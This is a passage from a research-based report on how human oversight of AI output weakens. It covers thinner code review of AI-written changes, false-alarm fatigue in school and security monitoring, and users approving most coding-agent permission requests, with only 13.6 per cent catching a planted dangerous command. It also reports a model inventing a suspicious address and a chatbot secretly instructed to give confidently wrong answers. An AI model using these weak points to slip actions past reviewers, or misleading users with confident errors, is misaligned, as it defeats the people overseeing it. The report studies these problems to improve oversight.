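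The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a substantive review, which He and colleagues define as one that includes a comment written by a person, fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Approvals without a written comment stayed at roughly half.

Because volume tripled, these percentages don't show how the number of reviews changed. The table starts from 100 pull requests in early 2025 and assumes that the percentages and volume figures cover the same months. Silent approvals are all human reviews minus the substantive ones.

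| Most that a person did | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Change in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7-fold |
| Approved silently | 50 | 146 | 2.9-fold |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 | 9-fold |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1-fold |

The number of substantive reviews grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Of the 210 additional pull requests in the table, only about 26 received a written comment from a person.

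A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully, and has less to add when an automated review has already raised the obvious points. Company policy also accounts for part of the decline, because late in the period the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. The researchers can describe these company-wide trends but can't separate the effect of higher volume from that of the new tools.

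Reviewers do not seem to have approved AI-written code with less scrutiny than other code. After the target was set, pull requests with the AI label were as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also drew about 9 per cent more human comments, and the time from first human review to final decision was about 20 per cent longer.

### Minutes per change

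The time available for each change is:

minutes per change = number of reviewers × minutes each spends reviewing ÷ number of changes

If the number of changes grows 3.1-fold, the number of reviewers grows 1.5-fold, and each reviewer's hours stay fixed, the time available per change falls to 48 per cent of what it was. A reviewer with 8 hours a week has 30 minutes for each of 16 changes, but only 15 minutes each if the load doubles to 32.

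The median pull request at the company also grew, from 35 lines to 61. Thirty minutes for 35 lines is 51 seconds a line, while 15 minutes for 61 lines is 15 seconds, a fall of 71 per cent. This somewhat overstates the fall, because the average pull request grew less than the median. Total lines changed per developer rose 2.4-fold, which implies a 58 per cent fall in the time per line.

A reviewer who kept to the old pace of 51 seconds a line would need 52 minutes for the median change. Reading all 32 changes would take about 28 hours a week, and eight hours would cover only 9 of them. The company's records look more like reviewers read some changes and skipped others than like they read every change less carefully, since each reviewer went on commenting on about the same number of changes and approved many more without comment. But the researchers did not measure how long anyone spent reading.

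A company can also let changes wait. Before volume took off, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a substantive review took more than about 63 hours from the first saved work to completion. This threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, the threshold peaked at about 66 hours and then fell because a growing share skipped substantive human review, which let the company keep up even though its reviewers did not get faster.

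### Few visible signs of damage

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly. Reverts also did not make up a larger share of individual developers' work after they started using AI. Both shares should have risen if the thinner reviews had let many more serious faults through.

He and colleagues also checked whether authors soon had to repair their AI-written code. Within seven days of merging a pull request with the AI label, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than after merging one without it. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. These authors were busier in general, and the difference between the two increases is too small to distinguish from chance.

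This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But if the company could do without so many human reviews and revert code no more often, some of those reviews may have been nominal, at least for faults serious enough to cause a revert. Alternatively, the automated reviews may have caught what people used to catch, as the results of Yang and colleagues make plausible, or newer models may have written fewer faults.

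The researchers treat merge and revert rates as coarse measures. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91 to 85 per cent. The merge rate is also a weak measure of quality when the standard for merging has changed, because a reviewer who approves everything produces a high one.

A revert is more informative, but it happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. An undiscovered security hole leaves no revert, and neither does a function that duplicates an existing one and makes the program harder to maintain. The revert rate also understates failures when the number of changes is growing. Suppose developers revert 20 of last month's 1,000 changes and submit 1,200 other changes this month. The reverts make up 1.6 per cent of this month's pull requests, although developers reverted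 2 per cent of last month's changes.

The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, adopting AI had raised the number of bug fixes per developer 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. This could be a sign of trouble if developers were repairing new faults, but they may have been clearing a backlog of old ones. The researchers can't tell which, because they had no access to the company's list of reported bugs.

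### Reading for design and intent

The company's records show that reviewers commented on a smaller share of changes, but not how they saw their work. To learn how developers see review, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at Microsoft, most with heavy review loads, for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They then surveyed a random sample of Microsoft developers in July and August 2026 and received 2,590 usable responses, a 9 per cent response rate. The median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review, so the 8 hours in the example above are realistic.

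Of those who compared their reviews with the ones they did before AI-assisted coding, 71 per cent said they now focused more on higher-level questions such as design and intent, while 14 per cent disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because automated tools had already dealt with the small problems. But reviewers also did it to cope with code changes that were too many or too large to read closely.

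The next table shows how often respondents encountered particular problems compared with before. Different respondents got different questions, so each row is based on roughly 240 to 320 answers. The remaining respondents in each row reported no change.

| Problem | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
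| The reviewer was less thorough than they wanted to be | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to work faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

Descriptions of code changes improved, probably because models write them readily. However, some interviewees said the descriptions often left out why the author had made the change. A reviewer who concentrates on intent needs that information, and an author who did not write the code may be unable to supply it. About a quarter of respondents said that, at least half the time, authors could not explain their changes. One interviewee described trying to coach a model by giving comments to the human author, who passed them along until the attempt failed.

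Reviewers used to read a colleague's code less closely if that colleague's code usually worked. That record is less useful when reviewers can't tell whether the colleague wrote the code, read it carefully or only submitted it. One interviewee now felt obliged to review every change as closely as an intern's work, so each review takes longer just as the number of changes grows.

Fifty-six per cent of respondents also felt more mentally drained by code review than before, while 24 per cent did not, and 53 per cent said they had less patience and focus for it. Tired reviewers may read code badly even when they have enough time.

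Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, find the same distinction in what practitioners write about their work. They used language models to sort 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads by topic, then built a theory of how the factors affect each other. In this theory, a heavier load makes reviews shallower because reviewers skim to get through the queue and become less willing to do the job well. Extra reviewing hours would reduce the skimming but could make reviewers even less willing if they dislike the work. Shallow reading also leaves reviewers with a poorer understanding of the code, which makes their next review harder.

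The researchers present this as a theory to test. It shows what practitioners believe, and a language model may have written some of the posts. Counts of actual reviews are also inconclusive, because whether the GitHub trends go up or down can depend on who is considered an independent reviewer.

*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) quotes a post by a developer whose team of six reviewers received 30 pull requests a day. If one person reviews each change and takes 30 minutes, each reviewer would spend two and a half hours a day on reviews, more than the median respondent at Microsoft spends. Baltes and colleagues found their 1,154 posts by searching for the phrase "AI slop", so the sample consists largely of people with complaints.

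### No lighter load with AI review

Eighty-two per cent of the respondents at Microsoft had used AI to help review code, an obvious response to having too much of it. Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI for review and having less difficulty keeping up. Respondents who had used it reported slightly more difficulty than those who had not.

This does not show that AI review makes the load heavier. Interviewees said they adopted it because they could no longer keep up, which would produce the same pattern. The comparison also has limited power to detect a benefit, because only 1 per cent of respondents had no exposure to AI reviews.

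Nevertheless, 78 per cent of respondents said AI had made their reviews better, and 68 per cent said it had made them faster. A tool can save time on each change even while the number of changes keeps rising. But a review can seem better without catching more faults, as in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues. At Microsoft, 54 per cent of respondents said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46 per cent said that at least half the time they worried their own review was insufficient after relying on AI.

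### Who does the explaining?

When an author submits code without saying what it is for or how they tested it, the reviewer has to find out. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, calls this work "reviewability debt". A correct change with no stated purpose can create more of it than an unfinished change whose author explains what is uncertain. Seventy-eight per cent of respondents said they have had more pull requests to review since AI-authored ones became common in their projects.

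The survey asked how willing respondents would be to accept code changes without further explanation if all automated tests had passed. For all eight types of change, they were less willing when AI had written the code. The gap was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. Fifty-two per cent would probably accept a human-written refactoring, compared with 20 per cent for one written by AI. For simple clean-up, the figures were 86 and 74 per cent. Hardly anyone would accept security-sensitive code without explanation, whether a human or AI had written it.

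These gaps probably overstate the effect of authorship. The question about AI-written code always came second, which encouraged respondents to compare it with the first, and its wording drew attention to the lack of a human explanation.

Many respondents also set conditions for reading an AI-authored change. Two-thirds wanted the tests to pass first, 57 per cent wanted a clear description, and 42 per cent looked for evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Sixty-five per cent were more likely to postpone or skip a change if its description was vague or generic.

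This sounds stricter than what happened at the company with the productivity target, where AI-authored changes were as likely as others to get a human review and about half of all pull requests received only a silent approval. People may describe their habits as stricter than they are. The settings also differ, because the researchers recruited many respondents through open-source projects, where a maintainer can usually leave a stranger's contribution unread. An employee whose company counts merged changes has less freedom to refuse a colleague's work, and so has less of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

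When asked what rules they would like, some respondents wanted authors to supply evidence suited to the risk. For a database change, that could be a test on realistic amounts of data and a plan for undoing it. Others wanted a limit on how many AI-authored pull requests could be open at once.

### The remedies developers prefer

The developers at Microsoft also favoured giving authors more of the work. Newman and colleagues asked them which remedies they had used or seen used, then had them choose the two most helpful. The table shows the five most popular remedies and three others.

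| Remedy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Management encourages or rewards code review | 27% | 16% |
| Authors request review only when a change is ready | 41% | 15% |
| The team blocks changes above a certain size | 18% | 11% |
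| The firm assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| The firm offers training or sessions to share knowledge | 12% | 10% |

The ranking favours common remedies, because few people vote for one they have never seen. Training ranks low, but roughly five in six of those who had seen it put it in their top two (10 ÷ 12), compared with about one in three for extra people or hours. This comparison is rough, because someone who has seen only two remedies has little choice about which to name.

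In a separate question about AI tools, respondents most favoured running an automated review before a person sees the change. Newman and colleagues recommend that teams require authors to run this review and deal with its comments themselves. One attraction is that the work falls on the person who decides how much code to submit, rather than on colleagues. An author who must spend 20 minutes checking each change has a reason to submit fewer.

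But an author who checks AI-written code is also a supervisor and has the same weaknesses as any other. Someone who submitted code without understanding it may approve it again after a second check.

All of these results are self-reports from one company, and the researchers point out that a remedy developers call helpful may not have improved their reviews. Nobody counted the faults reviewers caught before and after a team adopted a remedy. The interviews and the survey also disagree in places. Interviewees complained that code authors ignored their comments and repeated old mistakes, while survey respondents said both happened less often than before. The interviewees had heavier review loads, and some worked on older code, which may explain the difference.

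### Did Amazon make senior engineers sign off?

Another remedy is to require approval from an experienced engineer. In March 2026, news reports claimed that Amazon had done this after a series of failures on its shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four serious incidents in one week, citing the Financial Times. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes a six-hour outage that kept customers from checking out or opening their accounts.

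The claim that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes also comes from the Financial Times. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the newspaper had obtained an email in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, acknowledged that the site's availability had been poor. An internal briefing linked a "trend of incidents" to "Gen-AI assisted changes".

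Amazon said in a public statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false, and it told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior sign-off. It also said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

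The two accounts contradict each other about the sign-off rule, so the case is not evidence that a large firm adopted one or that it worked. Amazon does say it added a human check after a separate incident in its cloud computing business, which it blamed on misconfigured access controls. It now requires a second person's review for access to live systems. That rule governs who can reach those systems, whether or not AI wrote any code.

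Amazon's account of the shopping-site incident also describes a failure of supervision, in which an engineer acted on bad advice from the tool. A rule that applied only to AI-written code would not have covered this. The engineer or a reviewer would have had to know that the wiki was out of date to catch the error.

A sign-off rule like the one in the reports would also concentrate review work on a few people. Suppose a team has two senior engineers and eight others who each submit ten changes a week, about the rate that developers reached at the company with the productivity target. If AI assisted with every change, each senior engineer would have 40 to approve every week. That would take 10 hours at 15 minutes per change, or 20 hours at 30 minutes, not counting the time they spend reviewing each other's code or writing their own.

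Practitioners in the analysis by Agarwal, Miller and colleagues disagree about whether review rules slow a team down, and the researchers suggest that the answer depends on how many changes a rule covers. If the hypothetical team required senior approval only for changes that affect payments or customer data, which make up a tenth of the total, each senior engineer would have four changes to review a week and could spend an hour on each.

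## Do people keep checking when nearly every alert or request is harmless?

A teacher or code reviewer regularly finds something to correct, but a person who watches for rare dangers may go days without seeing one. Suppose a school district's software scans 100,000 pupil messages, and 10 of them reveal a real danger, such as a plan for self-harm. The software flags 95 per cent of the dangerous messages and only 1 per cent of the harmless ones. On average, it raises 9.5 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so about one alert in 106 is real.

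At two minutes an alert, reading the queue takes about 34 hours, or three and a half hours for each real danger. A reviewer who closed every alert unread would be right 99 per cent of the time. Even if better software made half as many false alarms, only one alert in 54 would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the software could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 10,500.

The problem also arises when dangers are less rare. *ESR Essentials*, a guide to measuring how well AI performs in medical imaging, gives the example of a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs. It detects 94 per cent of clots and correctly clears 95 per cent of patients without one. In a hospital where 3 per cent of patients have a clot, 63 per cent of its alerts are false.

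### Rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the searches contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of searches did. Real dangers are about as rare as this in the invented queue. A reviewer who missed 7 per cent of them would act on about 9 of the original 10, while one who missed 30 per cent would act on fewer than 7.

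Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect also occurs in radiologists and airport screeners, and researchers have found it hard to reduce.

One explanation is that people come to expect no targets and demand more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe this as the consistent finding of earlier research. People can still tell targets from other items about as well as before, but they may stop searching sooner.

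Another explanation is that people's minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 per cent of searches for some participants and 50 per cent for others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in misses between the two groups. However, the study relied on participants' reports of their own thoughts, and the researchers did not control who became distracted.

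These laboratory tasks may overstate the problem for someone who reads alerts. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which the effect appeared only when people were told after each answer whether they were right, because this feedback taught them how rare the targets were. A reviewer who dismisses a real danger may never learn of the mistake. But participants in the experiment by Dewis and colleagues missed more of the rare targets even without feedback. A reviewer can also learn how rare dangers are by investigating one harmless alert after another.

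### Alerts about pupils

Gaggle sells software that scans emails, documents and images in pupils' school accounts. Around 1,500 US school districts use it, according to Newsday. Human moderators review what the software flags and may pass it on to school administrators or, in severe cases, to the police, according to *Beyond the Classroom*.

The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, received more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework, according to an Associated Press analysis published by Fortune (2025). This queue is much better than the invented one, since about a third of the alerts had some substance and only about four arrived each day, few enough for an official to read with care.

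The queue may be short because Gaggle's moderators have already removed many false alarms. If so, the moderators now do the tedious part of the work. Gaggle describes them as trained safety professionals, while a lawsuit over its use in Lawrence alleges that outside contractors do the reviewing (AI Incident Database). Neither description includes how many flags a moderator reads in an hour or how often moderators dismiss a real danger. The Lawrence figures cover only alerts that reached the district, and companies generally keep their false-alarm rates private.

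Schools also differ over what counts as a false alarm. In the year to October 2024, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, Washington, about 10 per cent of the district's enrolment. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, reports that one girl had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene. A counsellor at another school welcomed alerts as a chance to meet pupils she didn't know. A reviewer who considers any alert a good enough reason for a conversation would not count any of them as false alarms.

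Gaggle's claims of success are just as hard to assess. The company says it saved 5,790 pupils' lives between 2018 and 2023, but EFF, a digital rights group, objects that Gaggle designed the measure itself.

The software can also act before school staff investigate. In Lawrence, it flagged a photography class's pictures as nudity and deleted them from the pupils' accounts. The school then called the pupils to the principal's office. Some pupils had backups, which showed that the alert was false (Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*). Without those backups, officials would have had to judge the accusation without seeing the pictures.

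### Exam recordings that nobody watched

People may also fail to open alerts at all. ProctorU, a company that supervises online exams, used to offer a cheap service in which software flagged suspicious behaviour, such as looking away from the screen or talking. The company sent these reports to instructors unchecked, on the condition that the instructors would check them (Inside Higher Ed).

In 2021, ProctorU announced that it would end its proctoring services that relied only on AI. eCampus News' *ProctorU ends use of software driven online proctoring* (2021) reports that faculty or administrators had reviewed only about 11 per cent of flagged sessions, according to ProctorU's data, and that an unrelated audit at the University of Iowa found that 14 per cent were reviewed there. Meazure Learning's *ProctorU to Discontinue Exam Integrity Services That Rely Exclusively on AI* concludes that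 these reviews were largely not happening.

The service was meant to save instructors time by pointing them to the important parts of a recording, but most apparently didn't review even those. Without that review, instructors can miss cheating, or accuse an innocent student by acting on a flag they haven't checked. ProctorU had a commercial interest in promoting human supervision, and the figures are too old to show how universities handle flags now. They do show that a contract requiring review can be weak evidence that anyone carries it out.

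### A cancelled gun alert

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, software that looks for guns in security-camera footage. One evening in October 2025, it mistook a pupil's bag of crisps for a gun outside Kenwood High School. Reviewers checked the alert quickly and correctly, but armed police still detained the pupil.

According to the school system's timeline, published by The Baltimore Banner, Omnilert sent the alert at 7:04 pm, and reviewers cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The pupil told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, finding only the bag.

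The reviewers were two senior school safety officials and a safety specialist from the county police. Under the district's procedure, they contact the police if they confirm an alert and do nothing more if they cancel it. Other staff receive both alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes" (East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*). A school spokesperson said the principal did not immediately realise the reviewers had cancelled this alert, according to a report carried by ABC 17 News.

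The reviewers therefore caught the error within two minutes, but this made no difference to the pupil. Although they could decline to call the police, the principal had the same alert and another way to contact the police. In the terms used by Sterz and colleagues, the reviewers had epistemic access but not enough causal power. Cancelling the alert could have stopped the response only if everyone able to act on it had noticed the cancellation.

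The superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do" by sending the alert to people who could verify it (Government Technology). This fairly describes the software and the initial review, but not the whole arrangement. WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that the responding officers questioned the alert too. Nobody in this case had become too used to false alarms to respond. The principal treated an unconfirmed alert as serious, understandably for a possible gun, and missed the message that corrected it.

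### Security analysts and a model's verdict

Companies and universities employ security analysts to investigate alerts about possible attacks on their computer systems. Most alerts are false, and many analysts are fatigued. Language models can now investigate an alert first and suggest a verdict. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of security analysts, identifies over-reliance on the models as a central concern.

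*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested this with 167 professional analysts. They judged emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing, meaning attempts to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. Each analyst received 25. One group saw the verdicts and explanations of a Microsoft AI agent, another saw the emails in the agent's order of priority but didn't know about the agent, and a control group worked without it.

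The agent had made no mistakes on the original 93 emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict and adding a plausible explanation. Each analyst's queue included one malicious email marked harmless and one harmless email marked malicious. The table shows how often analysts' answers matched the agent's verdict, both when they could see it and when they couldn't.

| Agent's verdict | Matching answers, verdict shown | Matching answers, control group |
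|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% |

The differences for "malicious" verdicts are small enough to be due to chance, which Bono takes as evidence that analysts didn't simply approve those verdicts. But analysts checked less when the agent called an email harmless, and an error there could let an attack through. When that verdict was wrong, analysts who saw it missed the danger 46 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent in the control group.

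Analysts also wrongly objected to fewer harmless emails when they saw the agent's verdict (14 per cent, compared with 35 per cent without it). The detection formula gives a rough *d′* of 1.2 with the verdict and 1.3 without it, so the verdict seems mainly to have made analysts less willing to object. Their reluctance was partly reasonable, because Bono had told them that 95 per cent of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were correct.

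Bono, who works for Microsoft, concludes that analysts should not review "harmless" verdicts, which is already how the product works. Based on his results, if the agent calls 20 emails harmless and one is malicious, analysts would catch the malicious one 54 per cent of the time and wrongly flag about 2.7 of the other 19, or about five false alarms for each catch. The experiment's scoring penalized a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm, so skipping the review scores slightly better. If a stolen password does more harm than five unnecessary investigations, the review could be worthwhile, depending on how much of the analysts' time it takes. If the agent makes fewer errors, each catch would come with more false alarms.

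### One hundred and eight alerts in a real security centre

Bono's analysts judged each email once and were paid based on their performance. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) followed analysts in a US university's security centre who used a model on live alerts. The model gathered evidence and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommended action. Six experienced analysts used it for 108 alerts between late April and the end of July 2026.

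The analysts reused at least part of the draft's text in 91 per cent of cases, but kept its verdict in only 67 per cent and its recommendation in 69 per cent. The model recommended no action on the 38 alerts it called harmless. Of the 70 it called uncertain or malicious, the analysts deleted the recommended action in 34, about half. Measuring only text reuse would have missed most of this disagreement.

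Many of the changes drew on local knowledge. Of the 40 alerts the model labelled uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless. The same unusual type of network connection had triggered 15 of these, and analysts knew it was ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. In another case, the model invented a suspicious web address, and an analyst discovered this by asking where it came from.

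The analysts clearly did more than click through. Among the three who handled at least ten alerts, the median time from loading an alert to closing it ranged from 7.6 to 20.6 minutes, though this includes interruptions and the model's running time. But their changes went mostly towards calling alerts harmless, and the researchers saw no case where an analyst added or strengthened a recommended action. Experts who know that most alerts are harmless would behave this way, but so would people whose threshold for reporting danger has risen. Banstola and colleagues did not have independent analysts repeat the investigations, so the records don't show which explanation is right. The analysts also chose which alerts to give the model, and to reduce the risk of missed errors, the researchers had given access only to analysts whom managers considered experienced.

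### Should a person review every alert?

Having a person review every alert removes most false alarms, but the person may also dismiss real attacks. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) illustrates this with a mathematical model in which the software detects 98.4 per cent of attacks and an analyst correctly recognises 90 per cent of those. If the analyst reviews everything, the final detection rate is about 88.5 per cent (0.984 × 0.90), compared with 97.1 per cent when the analyst has time to review only 12 per cent of alerts. Reviewing everything also reduces the share of harmless events that lead to action from 12.6 to 0.7 per cent.

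The calculation assumes that the analyst's accuracy stays at 90 per cent. If it fell to 70 per cent because attacks were rare, as in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, full review would detect only 69 per cent of attacks.

A simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) supports human review. It used a model's verdicts on 73 attack cases from a two-day test. When a person reviewed every alert, the simulated security team contained 32 of the cases, at a median of 28.7 minutes and with 76 reviews a day. When the model's confident verdicts took effect automatically, the team contained only 17, but at a median of 8.9 minutes and with 6 reviews a day. The automatic policy missed more because it closed alerts about real attacks that the model had judged harmless. It also led to about two wrongful actions a day, such as cutting off an engineer who was dealing with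 an incident.

These calculations lead to different conclusions because they use different assumptions about the software and the people reviewing its work. The earlier error formula implies that human review is worth the time when the software makes many mistakes, if reviewers are still reading carefully at the seventy-sixth review.

Firms that use models to score staff calls can also get mostly false alarms when breaches are rare, and they have legal duties towards the people they monitor. Suppose 40 of a call centre's 20,000 monthly calls contain a serious breach of its rules. A model that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest would flag about 435 calls, of which 36 contain a breach. A manager who dismissed every flag would miss these breaches, but disciplining staff without listening to the calls would be wrong about 11 times for every time it was right.

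### Permission to run a command

Coding agents raise the same problem when they ask for approval before acting. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Until August 2026, its default settings required the developer to approve each action. Most requests are harmless, so developers can get used to saying yes.

In Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, new users let an AI agent run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

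Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. Experienced users may also have had more reason to interrupt because they had not stopped any steps beforehand. The company cautions that some of the change may come from users adjusting the default settings to their preferences (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*).

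Users may interrupt an agent without having caught an error. They supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32 per cent of interruptions. In 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to continue alone. In agents that developers built themselves on Anthropic's models, 87 per cent of actions in simple tasks had some form of human oversight, but only 67 per cent in complex ones did.

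Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) provides more direct evidence. It reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests to carry out a single action. As with the tutors' approvals of LearnLM's drafts, this rate alone doesn't show how carefully users read the requests.

To find out whether people noticed dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the test replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. They caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

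The decline fits the idea that people stop reading after many harmless requests. However, about five in six testers missed the danger even early on, so fatigue during the session explains only part of the problem. These testers may already have had a habit of approving requests, or may not have understood the command. Testers who approve requests quickly may also be more likely to reach the fiftieth one, in which case the later figure partly reflects which testers got that far.

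The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. They knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic collected the data on its own product and had a reason to publicise the result, because it was making an automated check the default in place of most permission requests. An independent study could find a different catch rate.

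A catch rate of 13.6 per cent would give little protection in ordinary use. If a developer received 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 were dangerous, a dangerous request would appear about every ten working days. The developer would stop about one in seven of these dangerous requests.

Users look more closely at some decisions than at others. Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of requests for single actions. A plan is easier to judge against what the user wanted, but people may also reject one because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate doesn't prove that they catch more dangers. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, but its experiment did not test whether they catch more of the dangerous commands when they are asked to review only those changes.

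## Why do competent supervisors let errors pass, and does their skill last?

The professional testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment may have been saving effort, learned to trust Claude Code, or assumed that something else would block a harmful command. Calling this automation bias doesn't explain why they did it. The cause matters because a remedy for one can be useless against another. For example, more time helps a teacher who has been skimming essays, but not one who reads every word with the suggested mark already in mind.

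### Saving effort

Checking a suggested mark improves the result only when the mark is wrong. In the earlier example, a teacher checked 1,000 scripts and corrected 20 marks. At five minutes a script, that is about four hours of work for each correction. With the better model, the same work produced only 4 corrections, or about 21 hours for each. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of professional recruiters who received algorithmic recommendations, Dell'Acqua argues that a more accurate AI gives people less reason to make an effort. People working with a better algorithm can therefore get worse results.

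Saving effort isn't always a mistake. The fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues spent less time on statements when the AI's assessment was certain, with little loss. Saving effort becomes a problem when people also stop thinking about the cases the machine gets wrong.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with short problems that have a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people immediately think it costs 10. Participants could consult a chatbot while they worked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer, stated confidently, to others.

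The first experiment had 359 participants in a laboratory, 121 of whom worked without the chatbot. The third had 450 online participants, about half of whom earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each problem whether they were right. The table shows the share of problems participants solved.

| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
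| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Participants in the first experiment consulted the chatbot on just over half of the problems. When it gave them a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 80 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own judgement with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning.

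The 80 per cent figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, and participants without a chatbot also got more than half of the problems wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure. Wrong advice led participants to miss about three in ten of the problems they would otherwise have got right. The experiment also recorded only answers, so participants who checked the chatbot's reasoning and found it convincing were still counted as having surrendered.

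The chatbot was wrong about half the time, but participants who had it were still right slightly more often than those without it, at about 51 per cent. If they kept using it in the same way, access would lower their accuracy only if it were wrong on more than about 64 per cent of problems. Access also made them more confident, and a supervisor who feels sure has little reason to check again. Participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it, and their confidence did not fall significantly when they had received more wrong answers.

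Pay and feedback more than doubled the rate at which participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers, from 20 to 42 per cent. Shaw and Nave conclude that the combination reduces surrender without eliminating it. However, it also made participants much better at solving problems alone, and relative to what they could do alone, wrong advice still led them astray about as often. It reduced their correct answers by 28 per cent without pay and feedback (11.7 of 42.4 percentage points) and by 29 per cent with them (18.7 of 64.2). This comparison is rough because each participant in the third experiment solved only one problem without the chatbot.

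Participants who received pay also received feedback, so the experiment can't isolate effort as a cause. The pay gave them a reason to think harder, but the feedback also showed them that following the chatbot could lead to mistakes. An experiment that offered only pay would separate the two effects.

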